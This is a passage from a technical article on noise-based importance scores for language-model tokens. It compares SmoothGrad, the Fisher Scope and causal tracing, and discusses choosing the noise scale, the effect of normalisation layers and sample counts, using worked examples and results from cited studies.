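*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) uses the Fisher information to score tokens without adding noise. It derives an expected KL divergence of ℓ² tr(Fᵢ)/(2d) for noise vectors of fixed length ℓ in a random direction. Replacing ℓ² with dσ², the average squared length of Gaussian noise, gives the formula above.

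Computing the full trace would take many backward passes, but the Fisher Scope, one of the paper's three scores, takes only one. It finds the direction in the model's last hidden state in which a small change alters the prediction most, and scores each token by the length of the gradient along that direction. The score keeps one term of the trace, which is a sum of as many terms as the hidden state has coordinates. In Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over 1,000 passages, the leading direction accounts for about 37% of the hidden state's total sensitivity and the ten leading directions for about 65%. The share of the trace kept for an individual token can differ from that 37%, and is smaller if the token mainly moves the hidden state in other directions.

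Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recording how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. They used six models and two datasets, LAMBADA (stories whose last word depends on the whole passage) and German–English translation. Using 256 directions instead of one improved the result only slightly. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the Fisher Scope had a better average than both gradient × input and integrated gradients, but it beat the better of the two by only a small margin. In Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, for example, the average scores were −1.32 for the Fisher Scope, −1.28 for gradient × input and −0.26 for random choice, where lower is better. The test included neither SmoothGrad nor scores from actual noisy runs, so it supports the Fisher information as a measure of importance but doesn't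 show whether adding noise would do better.

### Noise on one token or on all of them

The comparison so far has put noise on one token at a time, whereas SmoothGrad normally adds it to every token at once.

With noise on every token, the mean change is about ½σ² times the sum of tr(Hᵢᵢ) over all tokens. In the three-token example, b causes the mean change of 0.01, but we can't tell that from the number alone. The root-mean-square change, 0.28, is also a single figure for the whole prompt. Neither measure can rank tokens unless noise is added to each token separately.

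The ε-weighted average can separate the tokens' effects when all of them receive noise at once. The noise on "James" is independent of the noise on "sport", so multiplying the output change by the noise on "James" and averaging over draws averages out the effect of the noise on "sport". One set of runs therefore gives a score for every token. For ten tokens and ten draws, that takes 11 runs instead of 101. However, the other tokens' noise makes the output vary more, so each score is less precise.

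Adding noise to one token at a time and adding it to all tokens at once can give different SmoothGrad scores, even in expectation. The scores agree if f is a sum of separate functions of each token, as in the three-token example. They differ if f = a · cos(10b), with both embeddings at zero. The slope in a is cos(10b), which is 1 when b has no noise but averages 0.61 when both tokens have noise with σ = 0.1. If a is "James" and b is "LeBron", 1 is the output's sensitivity to "James" when "LeBron" is intact, and 0.61 is its average sensitivity when "LeBron" is noisy too. Noise on one token is the better match for comparison with Noiser or occlusion, which also leave the rest of the prompt intact.

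Adding noise to all tokens at once also lets us measure how pairs of tokens interact. The mean output change doesn't show these interactions, because the interaction terms in the expansion contain the product of two independent noise vectors and average to zero. Multiplying the output change by the noise on both tokens, averaging over samples, and dividing by σ⁴ gives the interactions as mixed second derivatives of the smoothed function.

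Torop and colleagues estimate the same derivatives from gradients instead of outputs. They multiply the gradient at each noisy input by the noise added to that input, average the products, and divide by σ². This works even for ReLU networks, where averaging the Hessians directly would give zero. They tested the method on images and on data from breathing tests, but not on language models. For text, it could help with names such as "LeBron James", whose tokens carry overlapping information.

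## Choosing the noise scale

A noise-based score describes the slope of the output at the original prompt when the noise scale σ is small, and the model's average behaviour over a wide region around the prompt when σ is large. Scores computed at these two scales can rank the same tokens in opposite orders.

### One function at four noise scales

The function f = 2a + b² + 0.3 sin(10c) shows such a reversal. As before, a, b and c are the embeddings of three tokens, each a single number equal to zero, and only one of them receives noise at a time. The root-mean-square change in output is 2σ for a, √3 · σ² for b and 0.3 · √((1 − e^(−200σ²))/2) for c:

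| σ | a | b | c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.030 | c, a, b |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.017 | 0.197 | a, c, b |
| 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.156 | 0.212 | a, c, b |
| 2 | 4.000 | 6.928 | 0.212 | b, a, c |

At σ = 0.01, the sine is almost a straight line with slope 3, so c ranks first. But the sine can never move the output by more than 0.3, and once the noise spans full periods, the typical change for c levels off at 0.21. The change for b starts near zero because f is flat in b at the input, but it grows with the square of σ. It overtakes the change for c at about σ = 0.35 and the change for a at about σ = 1.15.

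As σ grows, the SmoothGrad score for c falls towards zero instead of levelling off. The slope at a noisy input is 3 cos(10ε), and the average of cos(kε) over Gaussian noise is exp(−k²σ²/2). With k = 10, smoothing multiplies the gradient of the sine term by exp(−50σ²). The score for c is 2.99 at σ = 0.01, 1.82 at 0.1 and 0.03 at 0.3, even though noise on c still moves the output by about 0.21 at σ = 0.3. A slower wave, sin(c), would keep 96% of its gradient at that noise scale. SmoothGrad thus removes details much finer than the noise and keeps broader trends.

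Taking more noise samples does not recover the lost detail, because it only brings the estimate closer to the smoothed gradient. Zhou and colleagues show that the smoothed gradient approaches the plain one only as the noise scale goes to zero.

Rounding limits how small σ can be. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format with a relative rounding error of up to 0.4%. Noise much smaller than 0.4% of a coordinate's value mostly disappears when added to it. Rounding also hides small changes in the output. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.004 apart, so a drop of 0.001 from a probability of 0.80 is lost.

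### What σ means in a space with thousands of dimensions

A noise vector with d coordinates has a length of about σ√d. With σ = 0.1, the length is about 2.8 for embeddings with 768 coordinates and 6.4 for embeddings with 4,096. The lengths of the embeddings also differ between models, so σ is hard to interpret without comparing the noise with the embeddings.

*Mapping the semantic void* gives the necessary figures for GPT-J, an open language model from 2021 with 50,257 tokens and 4,096 coordinates per embedding. The embeddings have an average length of about 2. Their mean, the centroid, has a length of 1.72, and the tokens lie at an average distance of 1.003 from it. About three quarters of an embedding's squared length is therefore common to all tokens, and only the remaining quarter distinguishes tokens from one another.

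These figures give three possible units for the noise:

| Unit | Size in GPT-J | σ at which the noise equals one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a coordinate | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Average length of an embedding | 2.0 | 0.031 |
| Typical distance between two tokens | 1.42 | 0.022 |

The first row comes from dividing 1.003 by √4,096 = 64. The third follows because the mean squared distance between two random points is twice their mean squared distance from the centroid.

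The standard deviation of the embedding coordinates across the vocabulary is easy to compute and gives every token the same σ. Noise at this scale is about as long as the difference between a typical token's embedding and the mean embedding. Experiments that trace factual recall often use three times this standard deviation. Some coordinates vary much more than others, which a single σ does not reflect.

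To scale noise by embedding length, one can either set a single σ from the average length or give each token noise in proportion to its own length. The choice matters because common tokens can have systematically shorter embeddings than rare ones, as they do in GPT-2. A single σ therefore disturbs "the" more, relative to its embedding length, than "LeBron". Proportional noise evens this out by adding more noise to "LeBron".

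The distance to the nearest token is a misleading unit for the noise scale, even though it seems to mark the point at which one word turns into another. In a high-dimensional space, very little of the noise points toward any particular token. Two tokens in GPT-J are typically 1.42 apart, so an embedding would have to move more than 0.71 toward another token to end up closer to it. Noise with a total length of 1.42 has a standard deviation of only σ = 0.022 in any single direction, which puts a move of 0.71 at 32 standard deviations from the mean. Even at σ = 0.1, where the noise is three times as long as the embedding, the original token usually remains the nearest.

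In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added uniform noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning a model on instructions. To test whether the noise changed any words, they added it to 5,200 training examples and looked up the nearest token to each noisy embedding. No token changed at the noise levels they used for training. In a second test on entire vocabularies, at most 0.4% of tokens changed, even with strong noise. They conclude that the noise leaves the semantic relationships between tokens intact. But the geometry alone would keep the nearest token the same even when the noise is much longer than the embedding, so the test can't show that the model still processes the word correctly.

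How much the noise disturbs the model depends on how many directions of the embedding affect the output. The relevant noise size would be σ if only one direction mattered, and σ√d, or 64σ, if all d = 4,096 directions mattered equally. A real model falls somewhere between these cases, so geometry can suggest a starting value for σ, but that value still needs testing on the model.

NEFTune draws each noise coordinate between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens in the sequence and α is a setting such as 5, 10 or 15. The noise over the whole sequence then has a length of about α/√3 for any L and d, so each token gets less noise in a longer prompt. With α = 5, the noise on each token has length 0.91 in a ten-token prompt and 0.09 in a thousand-token prompt. Using this scaling to compute importance scores would make short and long prompts hard to compare.

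### Normalisation layers

Most language models normalise the vector at each position before passing it to a layer's attention and feed-forward parts. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. LayerNorm, another common method, does the same after subtracting the coordinates' mean. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. The result depends almost entirely on the original vector's direction, so doubling the vector's length has almost no effect on what these parts receive.

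Random noise in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the embedding. If the noise is r times as long as the embedding, the cosine of the angle between the noisy and the original embedding is about 1/√(1 + r²). A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 a perpendicular one. For an average GPT-J embedding, this gives:

| σ | Noise length | Relative to embedding length | Cosine with original embedding |
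|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 64 | 32 | 0.03 |

The last three values of σ come from widely used software: Interpreto's example, Interpreto's default and Captum's default. On GPT-J, the first would disturb an embedding moderately, the second would leave less than a third of it in the normalised vector, and the third would leave almost nothing. Raising σ from 1 to 2 would lower the cosine only from 0.03 to 0.02, so the output drop should level off at large noise scales.

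Very large noise on "James" can hide both the word itself and the information from "LeBron" that the early layers add at that position. Each layer adds its output to the vector already there, and the next normalisation rescales the sum. If the noise makes that vector 64 long instead of 2, whatever the early layers add is tiny by comparison. Blanking the token with a zero vector removes the word without hiding the information from "LeBron".

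Some models also rescale their embeddings after looking them up. Gemma 2 multiplies them by √d, which is 48 in the 2-billion-parameter version. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 after this step is therefore equivalent to adding noise with σ of about 0.002 before it. One should measure the embeddings at the point where the noise is added.

### Why a percentage of the pixel range does not carry over

The rule of setting σ between 10% and 20% of the pixel range relies on pixel values having the same limits in every image. If pixel values were spread evenly between these limits, their standard deviation would be 29% of the range, so a σ of 15% of the range would be about half their standard deviation.

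For embeddings, the range depends on the rarest values in the table. GPT-J's table contains about 206 million numbers. If they all followed one normal distribution, the largest and smallest would be about 11.5 standard deviations apart, and 15% of that is 1.7 standard deviations. Relative to how much the values vary, the same rule would give more than three times as much noise as for pixels. A single extreme coordinate would increase the noise further, even if the other embeddings stayed the same. If the range came from the prompt alone, σ would grow with the prompt's length, because a longer prompt contains more numbers and so more extreme ones.

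Even for images, the rule has the weakness that noise can push a pixel below black or above white, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*. They ran SmoothGrad on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with σ at 20% of the range and 50 draws each. About 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, with some in every photograph. A black pixel leaves the range in half of all draws, while a mid-grey pixel rarely does because both limits are 2.5 standard deviations away.

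Their remedy, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel value its own noise scale:

σᵢ = δᵢ / (√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here δᵢ is the distance from the value to the nearer limit, erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is a confidence level, set to 0.95, which makes the denominator 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.5 gets σ = 0.22 and a pixel at 0.1 gets σ = 0.045. For evenly spread pixels, the expected share of invalid values is 1.4%, compared with 16% for SmoothGrad.

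As a side effect, AdaptGrad adds no noise to a completely black or white pixel, so it does not smooth the function in that pixel's direction. The amount of smoothing depends on brightness, so a difference between two pixels' scores may come partly from unequal smoothing.

AdaptGrad needs lower and upper limits for each coordinate, but token embeddings have no predefined limits. One could use the smallest and largest values of each coordinate across the vocabulary. But a noisy vector can stay within the limits for all 4,096 coordinates and still not be the embedding of any token.

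### Stability and locality

A larger σ makes explanations more stable because the noisy copies of two neighbouring inputs overlap more. Agarwal and colleagues give M/(2σ) as an upper limit on how fast SmoothGrad can change as the input moves, where M is the length of the longest gradient. The constant 1/2 in this limit is too small, as the earlier example of |x| showed.

The proof bounds the difference between two averaged gradients by M times the integral of |p − q|, where p and q are the densities of the noisy inputs around the two points. It then mistakenly replaces this integral with the total variation distance, which is half as large. Restoring the missing factor of 2 gives a valid bound of M/σ.

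Stein's lemma gives the best possible constant. For a direction u of length 1, SmoothGrad changes at the rate

E[∇f(x + ε)(ε · u)] / σ²

The gradient has length at most M, and the average of |ε · u| is 0.80σ, so the rate is at most 0.80M/σ in any number of dimensions. The function M|x| reaches this limit.

Even the corrected limit guarantees little for text, because at usable noise scales it is informative only for slight shifts of an embedding, not for a change of word. If no gradient is longer than M, two averages of gradients cannot differ by more than 2M, so the limit adds information only for inputs less than 2.5σ apart. Two GPT-J token embeddings are typically 1.42 apart, so σ would have to be at least 0.57 to cover replacing one token with another. The noise would then be 18 times as long as an average embedding.

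The limit also assumes infinitely many draws. When Agarwal and colleagues varied σ² between 0.01 and 1 for their bankruptcy classifier, explanations of neighbouring inputs became similar after fewer draws when the noise was smaller. This is consistent with the theorem, because with few draws, random error in the estimate also makes explanations differ.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study another kind of stability, namely whether networks trained on different data give similar explanations. They trained two ResNet50 image classifiers on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their gradients for the same test images. They took each network's 500 highest-scoring pixels and measured overlap as the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Smoothing with σ at 15% of the pixel range raised the overlap from 0.061 to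 0.122, or from about 57 shared pixels to about 109.

Their main measure, the distance between two gradient maps, also fell steadily as σ increased. That result is harder to interpret because smoothing shrinks gradients, as it does for the sine term, and two maps that both shrink towards zero become closer even if they agree no better on which pixels matter. The pixel overlap does not have this problem. Smoothing did not improve every measure. For two newer architectures, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, structural similarity between their integrated-gradients maps fell from 0.268 to 0.242, although the overlap of the top pixels rose.

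More noise makes the result more stable but less specific to the exact input. Ye and Farnia define fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed and the plain gradient, and prove that it is at most a constant times σ√m, where m is the number of input coordinates. The constant is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and σ√m is the typical length of the noise vector. For small noise, the actual error is usually much smaller than this bound, because the first-order effects of opposite noise vectors cancel. In the sine example, the error is about 150σ², which is 0.015 at σ = 0.01.

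A plain gradient has zero fidelity error by definition, yet it can be near zero for an important input where the output is flat. Low fidelity error in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee that an attribution is faithful.

Ye and Farnia recommend high fidelity for finding the cause of a particular error and high stability for discovering general patterns in the data. The same distinction applies to text. Someone who wants to know why one model answered "football" to the LeBron James prompt needs to know how that model behaves close to that prompt. Someone who wants to know which words generally indicate a sport can accept more smoothing, because the quirks of one network would obscure the general pattern.

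### Inputs unlike the training data

A larger σ strengthens the objection that noisy embeddings are unlike anything in the training data. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues reply that bounded noise limits this problem, so Noiser keeps the noise small enough to preserve the original prediction.

Unbounded noise can move an embedding far enough to change how the model defines the token. *Mapping the semantic void* describes experiments that moved a token's embedding away from its original position in GPT-J and asked the model to define the word. For " hatred", the definition remained a strong feeling of dislike after small shifts in one direction. Larger shifts made it circular, and still larger ones produced "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Shifts in random directions degraded the definition in a similar way. The model also gave fluent definitions for random points in embedding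 space, mostly about people who belong to groups.

Heavy noise may cause the model to process an embedding as a word with a different meaning, rather than as a blank. The output drop then includes the effect of that misleading meaning, so a token can get a high score even if the original carried little useful content.

An unchanged prediction also does not prove that the model can't detect the noise. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. Each model was shown two sentences, with Gaussian noise added to its activations for one of them, and asked which sentence had the noise. With enough noise, every model was right in at least about 80% of cases, and most reached 100%.

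The models could still understand the text at these noise levels. A control experiment added noise to one of two sentences and asked a simple question about their content, such as which was about animals. Each model had a range of σ in which it located the noise better than chance and still answered at least 95% of the control questions correctly.

When shown one sentence at a time, the models wrongly labeled at most 12.6% of clean sentences as perturbed. At the upper end of the range, most models correctly labeled at least 95.9% of noisy sentences. Olmo 3.1, whose training checkpoints are public, could already locate the noise at above-chance accuracy after pre-training.

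These experiments added noise to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in every layer, not to the input embeddings. The models located the noise slightly more easily when it was added only in the first third of the layers, which suggests that early noise leaves a clear trace, but noise on the embeddings alone is still a different case. The results weaken the argument that noise is harmless as long as the prediction stays the same. They also suggest a stricter limit on the noise scale, because each model did no better than chance at locating noise below a certain level.

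The usable ranges confirm that σ has no common meaning across models:

| Model | Lowest σ | Highest σ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The lower limit for Seed-OSS-36B is 35 times the upper limit for Mistral-Small-24B. Noise too weak to noticeably affect Seed-OSS-36B can therefore prevent Mistral-Small-24B from answering simple questions reliably.

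Some models have been trained on noisy embeddings. Jain and colleagues did this because it improved the models' answers. After fine-tuning on one dataset, LLaMA-2-7B won 65% of comparisons with an older model when trained with noise, up from 30% without it, as judged by GPT-4. The objection that noisy embeddings are unfamiliar is weaker for such a model, up to the size of the noise used in training. Noise tests mostly use models that were trained without such noise, or whose developers have not said whether they used it.

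### Sweeping the noise scale

Since no formula gives the right σ for a new model, the safest approach is to compute the scores at several scales and show how much the ranking depends on the choice:

1. Measure the standard deviation of the embedding coordinates and the average embedding length at the point where the noise goes in.
2. Choose scales that cover a wide range in equal ratios, for example 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 coordinate standard deviations.
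3. Draw one set of noise vectors with σ = 1 and multiply it by each scale. Reusing the same directions ensures that differences between scales do not come from different draws.
4. Compute every token's score at every scale, using the same target output and the same measure of change.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the token rankings for each pair of scales.
6. Repeat one scale with new noise vectors. The correlation between the two runs shows how much disagreement chance alone produces.

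For a ten-token prompt with ten draws per token, testing six scales takes 601 runs of the model, including one clean run that all the scales share. In the three-token example, the correlation between the rankings by root-mean-square change is 0.5 between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.3, −0.5 between σ = 0.3 and σ = 2, and −1 between σ = 0.01 and σ = 2. A user who tried only one of these scales would not see that the ranking can reverse.

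While the root-mean-square change grows in proportion to σ, it measures the length of the gradient. To measure local sensitivity, one can use the largest scale at which this proportionality approximately holds, since rounding affects larger changes less. For token c, the ratio of change to noise stays within 10% of its small-noise value up to about σ = 0.047. To study what happens when the model loses a token, a better choice is the smallest scale at which the scores stop changing much. Occlusion is a useful comparison here because it removes the token without adding a long random vector.

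Experimenters should choose σ to suit their question, before seeing which words score highest. When they publish scores, they should report σ both as a number and relative to the embeddings, explain why they chose it, and give the correlations with scores at smaller and larger scales. For GPT-J, they might report that they chose σ = 0.008 to measure local sensitivity, and that this is half a coordinate standard deviation and makes the noise a quarter as long as an average embedding. They would then give the rank correlations with the results at σ = 0.004 and σ = 0.016.

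## What causal tracing shows about noise level

Causal tracing is a method for finding where in a language model a fact takes effect, and it starts by adding noise to input embeddings. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced this version of the method and set the noise scale to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Researchers still use that setting, and a few have tested how much their results depend on it.

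### Three runs of the model

For the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", causal tracing works as follows:

1. In the clean run, run the model on the original prompt, save all hidden states and record the probability of "basketball".
2. In the corrupted run, add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens, here "LeBron James", and record the probability again.
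3. In the restored run, repeat the corrupted run but replace one hidden state, at one token position and one layer, with the state saved from the clean run. Let the later layers continue from there and record how much of the lost probability comes back.

Repeating step 3 for every position and layer shows which states can bring the answer back. Meng and colleagues define the total effect as the fall in the answer's probability from the clean run to the corrupted run, and a state's indirect effect as the rise from the corrupted run to the run with that state restored.

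Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten noise draws per prompt. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one state at the last subject token, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers (the feed-forward parts of the model) at the same token recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. From this, they concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve the fact while the model processes the last subject token.

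The total effect is an importance score for a group of tokens. It is the same drop in output that the one-token procedure measures, but with noise added to the whole group. The subjects in these prompts score 18.5 percentage points on average, and computing the score takes only the first two kinds of run. Causal tracing assumes the subject is important, so it doesn't score the other tokens.

### Why three standard deviations

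Meng and colleagues chose this level because weaker noise left them too little to restore. At one standard deviation, the average total effect was very small, though they give no figure.

The average drop may be small because rises in probability cancelled falls, so it doesn't prove that the model tolerated the noise. The softmax can make rises larger than falls at probabilities as low as these, which averaged 27%.

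"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also reports results for uniform noise between −3 and 3 standard deviations. The effects were smaller than with Gaussian noise but still large enough for tracing. This uniform noise has a standard deviation of 3/√3 ≈ 1.7 times that of the embeddings, so it is weaker than the Gaussian noise as well as differently shaped. With 1,600 coordinates per embedding, the shape probably matters much less than the strength. The result is therefore better evidence that 1.7 standard deviations are enough for tracing than that the shape of the noise matters.

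Another check used noise drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. This noise is strongest in the directions where embeddings differ most. It has the same average variance per coordinate as the one-standard-deviation noise that barely worked, yet its effects were strong enough for tracing. This suggests that the direction of the noise matters, although the nonzero mean also shifts every noisy embedding the same way and may explain part of the effect.

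The conventional noise level is three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, but researchers compute that standard deviation in different ways. Meng and colleagues measured it over a body of text, where common tokens count many times, while others use the whole embedding table. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues set the noise scale to 0.025 to match the size of the model's embeddings. That is only 1.6 times the standard deviation across GPT-J's vocabulary, about 0.016. At that scale, the noise is 0.8 times as long as an average embedding, whereas tripling 0.016 would make it 1.5 times as long.

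### Four noise levels on one model

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, varied the noise scale on Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. The target was a logit difference, for example "Virginia" minus "Milan" after "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". For 128 facts, they measured how far noise on the subject lowered this difference and how much of it came back when they restored the contribution of one particular expert in layer 44:

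| Noise, in embedding standard deviations | Mean drop in logit difference | Restored by the expert | Share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 | 8% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 | 8% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 | 8% |

Doubling the noise from one to two standard deviations multiplied the drop by 3.9. This is close to the factor of 4 predicted by the small-noise formula, in which the mean output change grows with σ². Beyond two standard deviations, the drop levelled off. The noise scale changed the subject's importance score almost fivefold, but the expert's share of the drop stayed at about 8% throughout.

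The drops are probably larger than they would be for facts in general, because Lu and colleagues kept only facts for which noise at three standard deviations lowered the logit difference by at least 0.5.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the success of noise corruption depends heavily on the noise level. They cite *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* for the finding that noise just slightly below the original level lets the model recover the correct answer. But the January 2024 version of that paper reports no experiment with weaker noise, so the claim isn't backed by a specific model, task or number there. In Qwen3, reducing the noise from three standard deviations to two preserved 86% of the drop in logit difference. Reducing it to one preserved only 22%, which fits the very small effects that Meng and colleagues saw at that level. These figures don't refute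 the warning, because the logit difference can fall a long way while the correct answer still ranks first. But they show that the effect weakens most sharply below two standard deviations.

### Swapping in a similar token

Instead of adding noise, one can corrupt a prompt by replacing its subject with a similar one. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods using 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal numbers of tokens, such as a pair about the sports Honus Wagner (baseball) and Don Shula (football) play. They ran GPT-2 XL on the corrupted prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token.

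The restoring effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replacement, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement across different numbers of restored layers. Restoring MLP layers one at a time didn't give a strong peak in the middle layers with either method. The evidence that the model recalls facts in its middle MLP layers is therefore weaker than the original experiment suggests.

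Replacing tokens sometimes gives a sharper peak than adding noise. Zhang and Nanda traced simple arithmetic problems in GPT-J by either adding noise to the two numbers or replacing them with other numbers. Replacement gave the sharper peak for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four, but the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

The experiment on attention heads, the units that move information between token positions, used prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The second "John" was corrupted, either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary". A head counted as important if restoring its original output had an effect at least two standard deviations from the average. When the effect was measured by logit difference, replacement identified seven heads, and noise identified the same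 seven plus one more. When it was measured by probability, replacement identified six heads and noise seven, with only four in common. All of these heads belong to a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand.

The disagreement was larger when GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. When measured by logit difference, replacement identified five heads and noise identified eight, with three in common. Four of the five heads identified by replacement matched earlier research on this task, while the maps from noise showed little clear structure.

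### Why the two corruptions differ

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms because it produces embeddings that did not occur in training. They present three pieces of evidence, which they call tentative, from the John and Mary prompts.

Noise and replacement gave different results for one head in the first layer, which helps the model notice the repeated name. With noise, the head appeared to harm the answer when its effect was measured by probability, but this never happened with replacement. The head reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

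They also examined the heads that copy a name into the answer. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After replacement, the pattern was the same with the two names exchanged. After noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Zhang and Nanda interpret this split as a sign that the mechanism is broken, but lost information alone could produce much of it, because without information about which name appeared twice, there is little basis for favoring either one.

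Their restoration test is more convincing. They restored the heads that normally steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. This brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after replacement, on a scale where 1 is the clean run, but only to 0.49 after noise. If noise had merely hidden which name was repeated, restoring the heads that carry this information should have worked about as well as it did after replacement.

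There is still a good case for noise, since it needs no matching prompt. Zhang and Nanda accept it where no similar token of the same length exists. Otherwise they recommend replacing the token with a similar one, but they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", adding noise and substituting random names identified the same five heads by logit difference.

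Noise also removes information without supplying a competing answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right completion, and the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.48 to 0.03. Adding noise to the second "John" instead lowers it to 0.13. The token's importance score is therefore 0.45 by replacement and 0.35 by noise. The replacement score includes the effect of the new evidence for "John", while the noise score includes any damage from the unfamiliar embedding.

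### Practice in 2026

Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had made little recent use of noise corruption, but three papers from June 2026 use it at the original noise level. One is Lu and colleagues' work on mixture-of-experts models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studies how models weigh conflicting sources, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studies models that fill in masked tokens step by step instead of writing from left to right.

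| Study | Embeddings that set the standard deviation | Draws per prompt | Noise levels, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Whole embedding table | 1 | 3; also 1, 2 and 4 for one result |
| Pradhan and Goley | Not specified further | 10 | 3 |
| Park and Jo | Subject tokens, for each model | Not stated | 3 |

The papers set the noise level at three times the standard deviation of embeddings, but they measure that standard deviation on different sets of embeddings, so the amount of noise differs. Only Lu and colleagues test other noise levels, and only for Qwen3. They list the lack of repeated noise draws as a limitation.

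Tracing pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token in two masked diffusion models, as it did in two ordinary language models of similar size. Park and Jo then repeated the search in the diffusion models without noise, once using gradients multiplied by activations and once setting MLP outputs to zero. Both methods pointed to the same region. This agreement supports a claim about location better than testing more noise levels would, because neither method uses noisy embeddings.

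Pradhan and Goley come closest to measuring token importance. Their prompts contain a group chat in which four sources give conflicting estimates, and they add noise to the words one analyst uses to describe a method and statistics. They measure recovery as the share of the noise's effect that a restored state undoes. This share becomes unstable when the noise has almost no effect. For example, if the noise moves the model's expected first digit only from 7.00 to 6.99, a restoration that moves it by 0.02 counts as 200% recovery. They reduce this instability by capping extreme values at the 5th and 95th percentiles.

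### What carries over to token importance

The corrupted run in causal tracing can be used directly to estimate token importance, since the drop in output is itself an importance score. This score also avoids the unstable division in Pradhan and Goley's measure, because a drop near zero is a valid result for an unimportant token.

In the Qwen3 figures, the drop changes little beyond two or three standard deviations of the embedding table, so that range is a reasonable starting point for studying what the model loses without a token. It is far too much noise for measuring local sensitivity. Lu and colleagues always put the noise on the subject, so their results can't show whether the ranking of tokens would stay the same at different noise levels. The expert's steady 8% share isn't evidence about the ranking either, because it compares parts of the model, not parts of the prompt.

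The findings about MLP layers and attention heads concern only where the model processes information, and knowing the location has limited practical use. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing a fact overlapped with the layers that tracing identified but did not exactly match them, so they chose which layers to edit by testing them directly.

The prominence of the last subject token in causal tracing does not establish that token's importance as input. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "James" also contains information that attention has brought over from "LeBron", so restoring that state can bring back "basketball" even if the embedding of "James" contributed little. Tracing can also point to an earlier token, as when Meng and colleagues found that the states at "Mitsubishi", not those at "Electric", were decisive for a prompt about the location of Mitsubishi Electric's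 headquarters. Measuring how much each token of a name matters as input requires adding noise to the tokens separately and comparing the drops.

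## How many noise samples are needed

Noise-based scores are averages over random draws, so they change somewhat when the method is rerun with new noise. If single draws have a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of the average of n draws, called the standard error, is s/√n. Halving it therefore takes four times as many draws. The number of draws needed to come within 10% of the true value ranges from a few to hundreds of thousands, depending on the estimator.

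The estimates below assume that the noise is small enough for f to be nearly linear. Unless stated otherwise, they are for a prompt of ten tokens with 768 coordinates each, or D = 7,680 coordinates in total.

### The size of the change

The mean squared change is fairly easy to estimate. If f is linear, noise on token i changes the output by gᵢ · ε, which is σ‖gᵢ‖ times a standard normal number z. The squared change is σ²‖gᵢ‖²z². Since z² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, the average over n draws has a relative error of

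√(2/n)

The relative standard error of the average squared change in output is about 45% with 10 noise draws and 10% with 200. Taking the square root of the average roughly halves both figures. The number of embedding coordinates doesn't matter, because only the part of the noise along the gradient changes the output.

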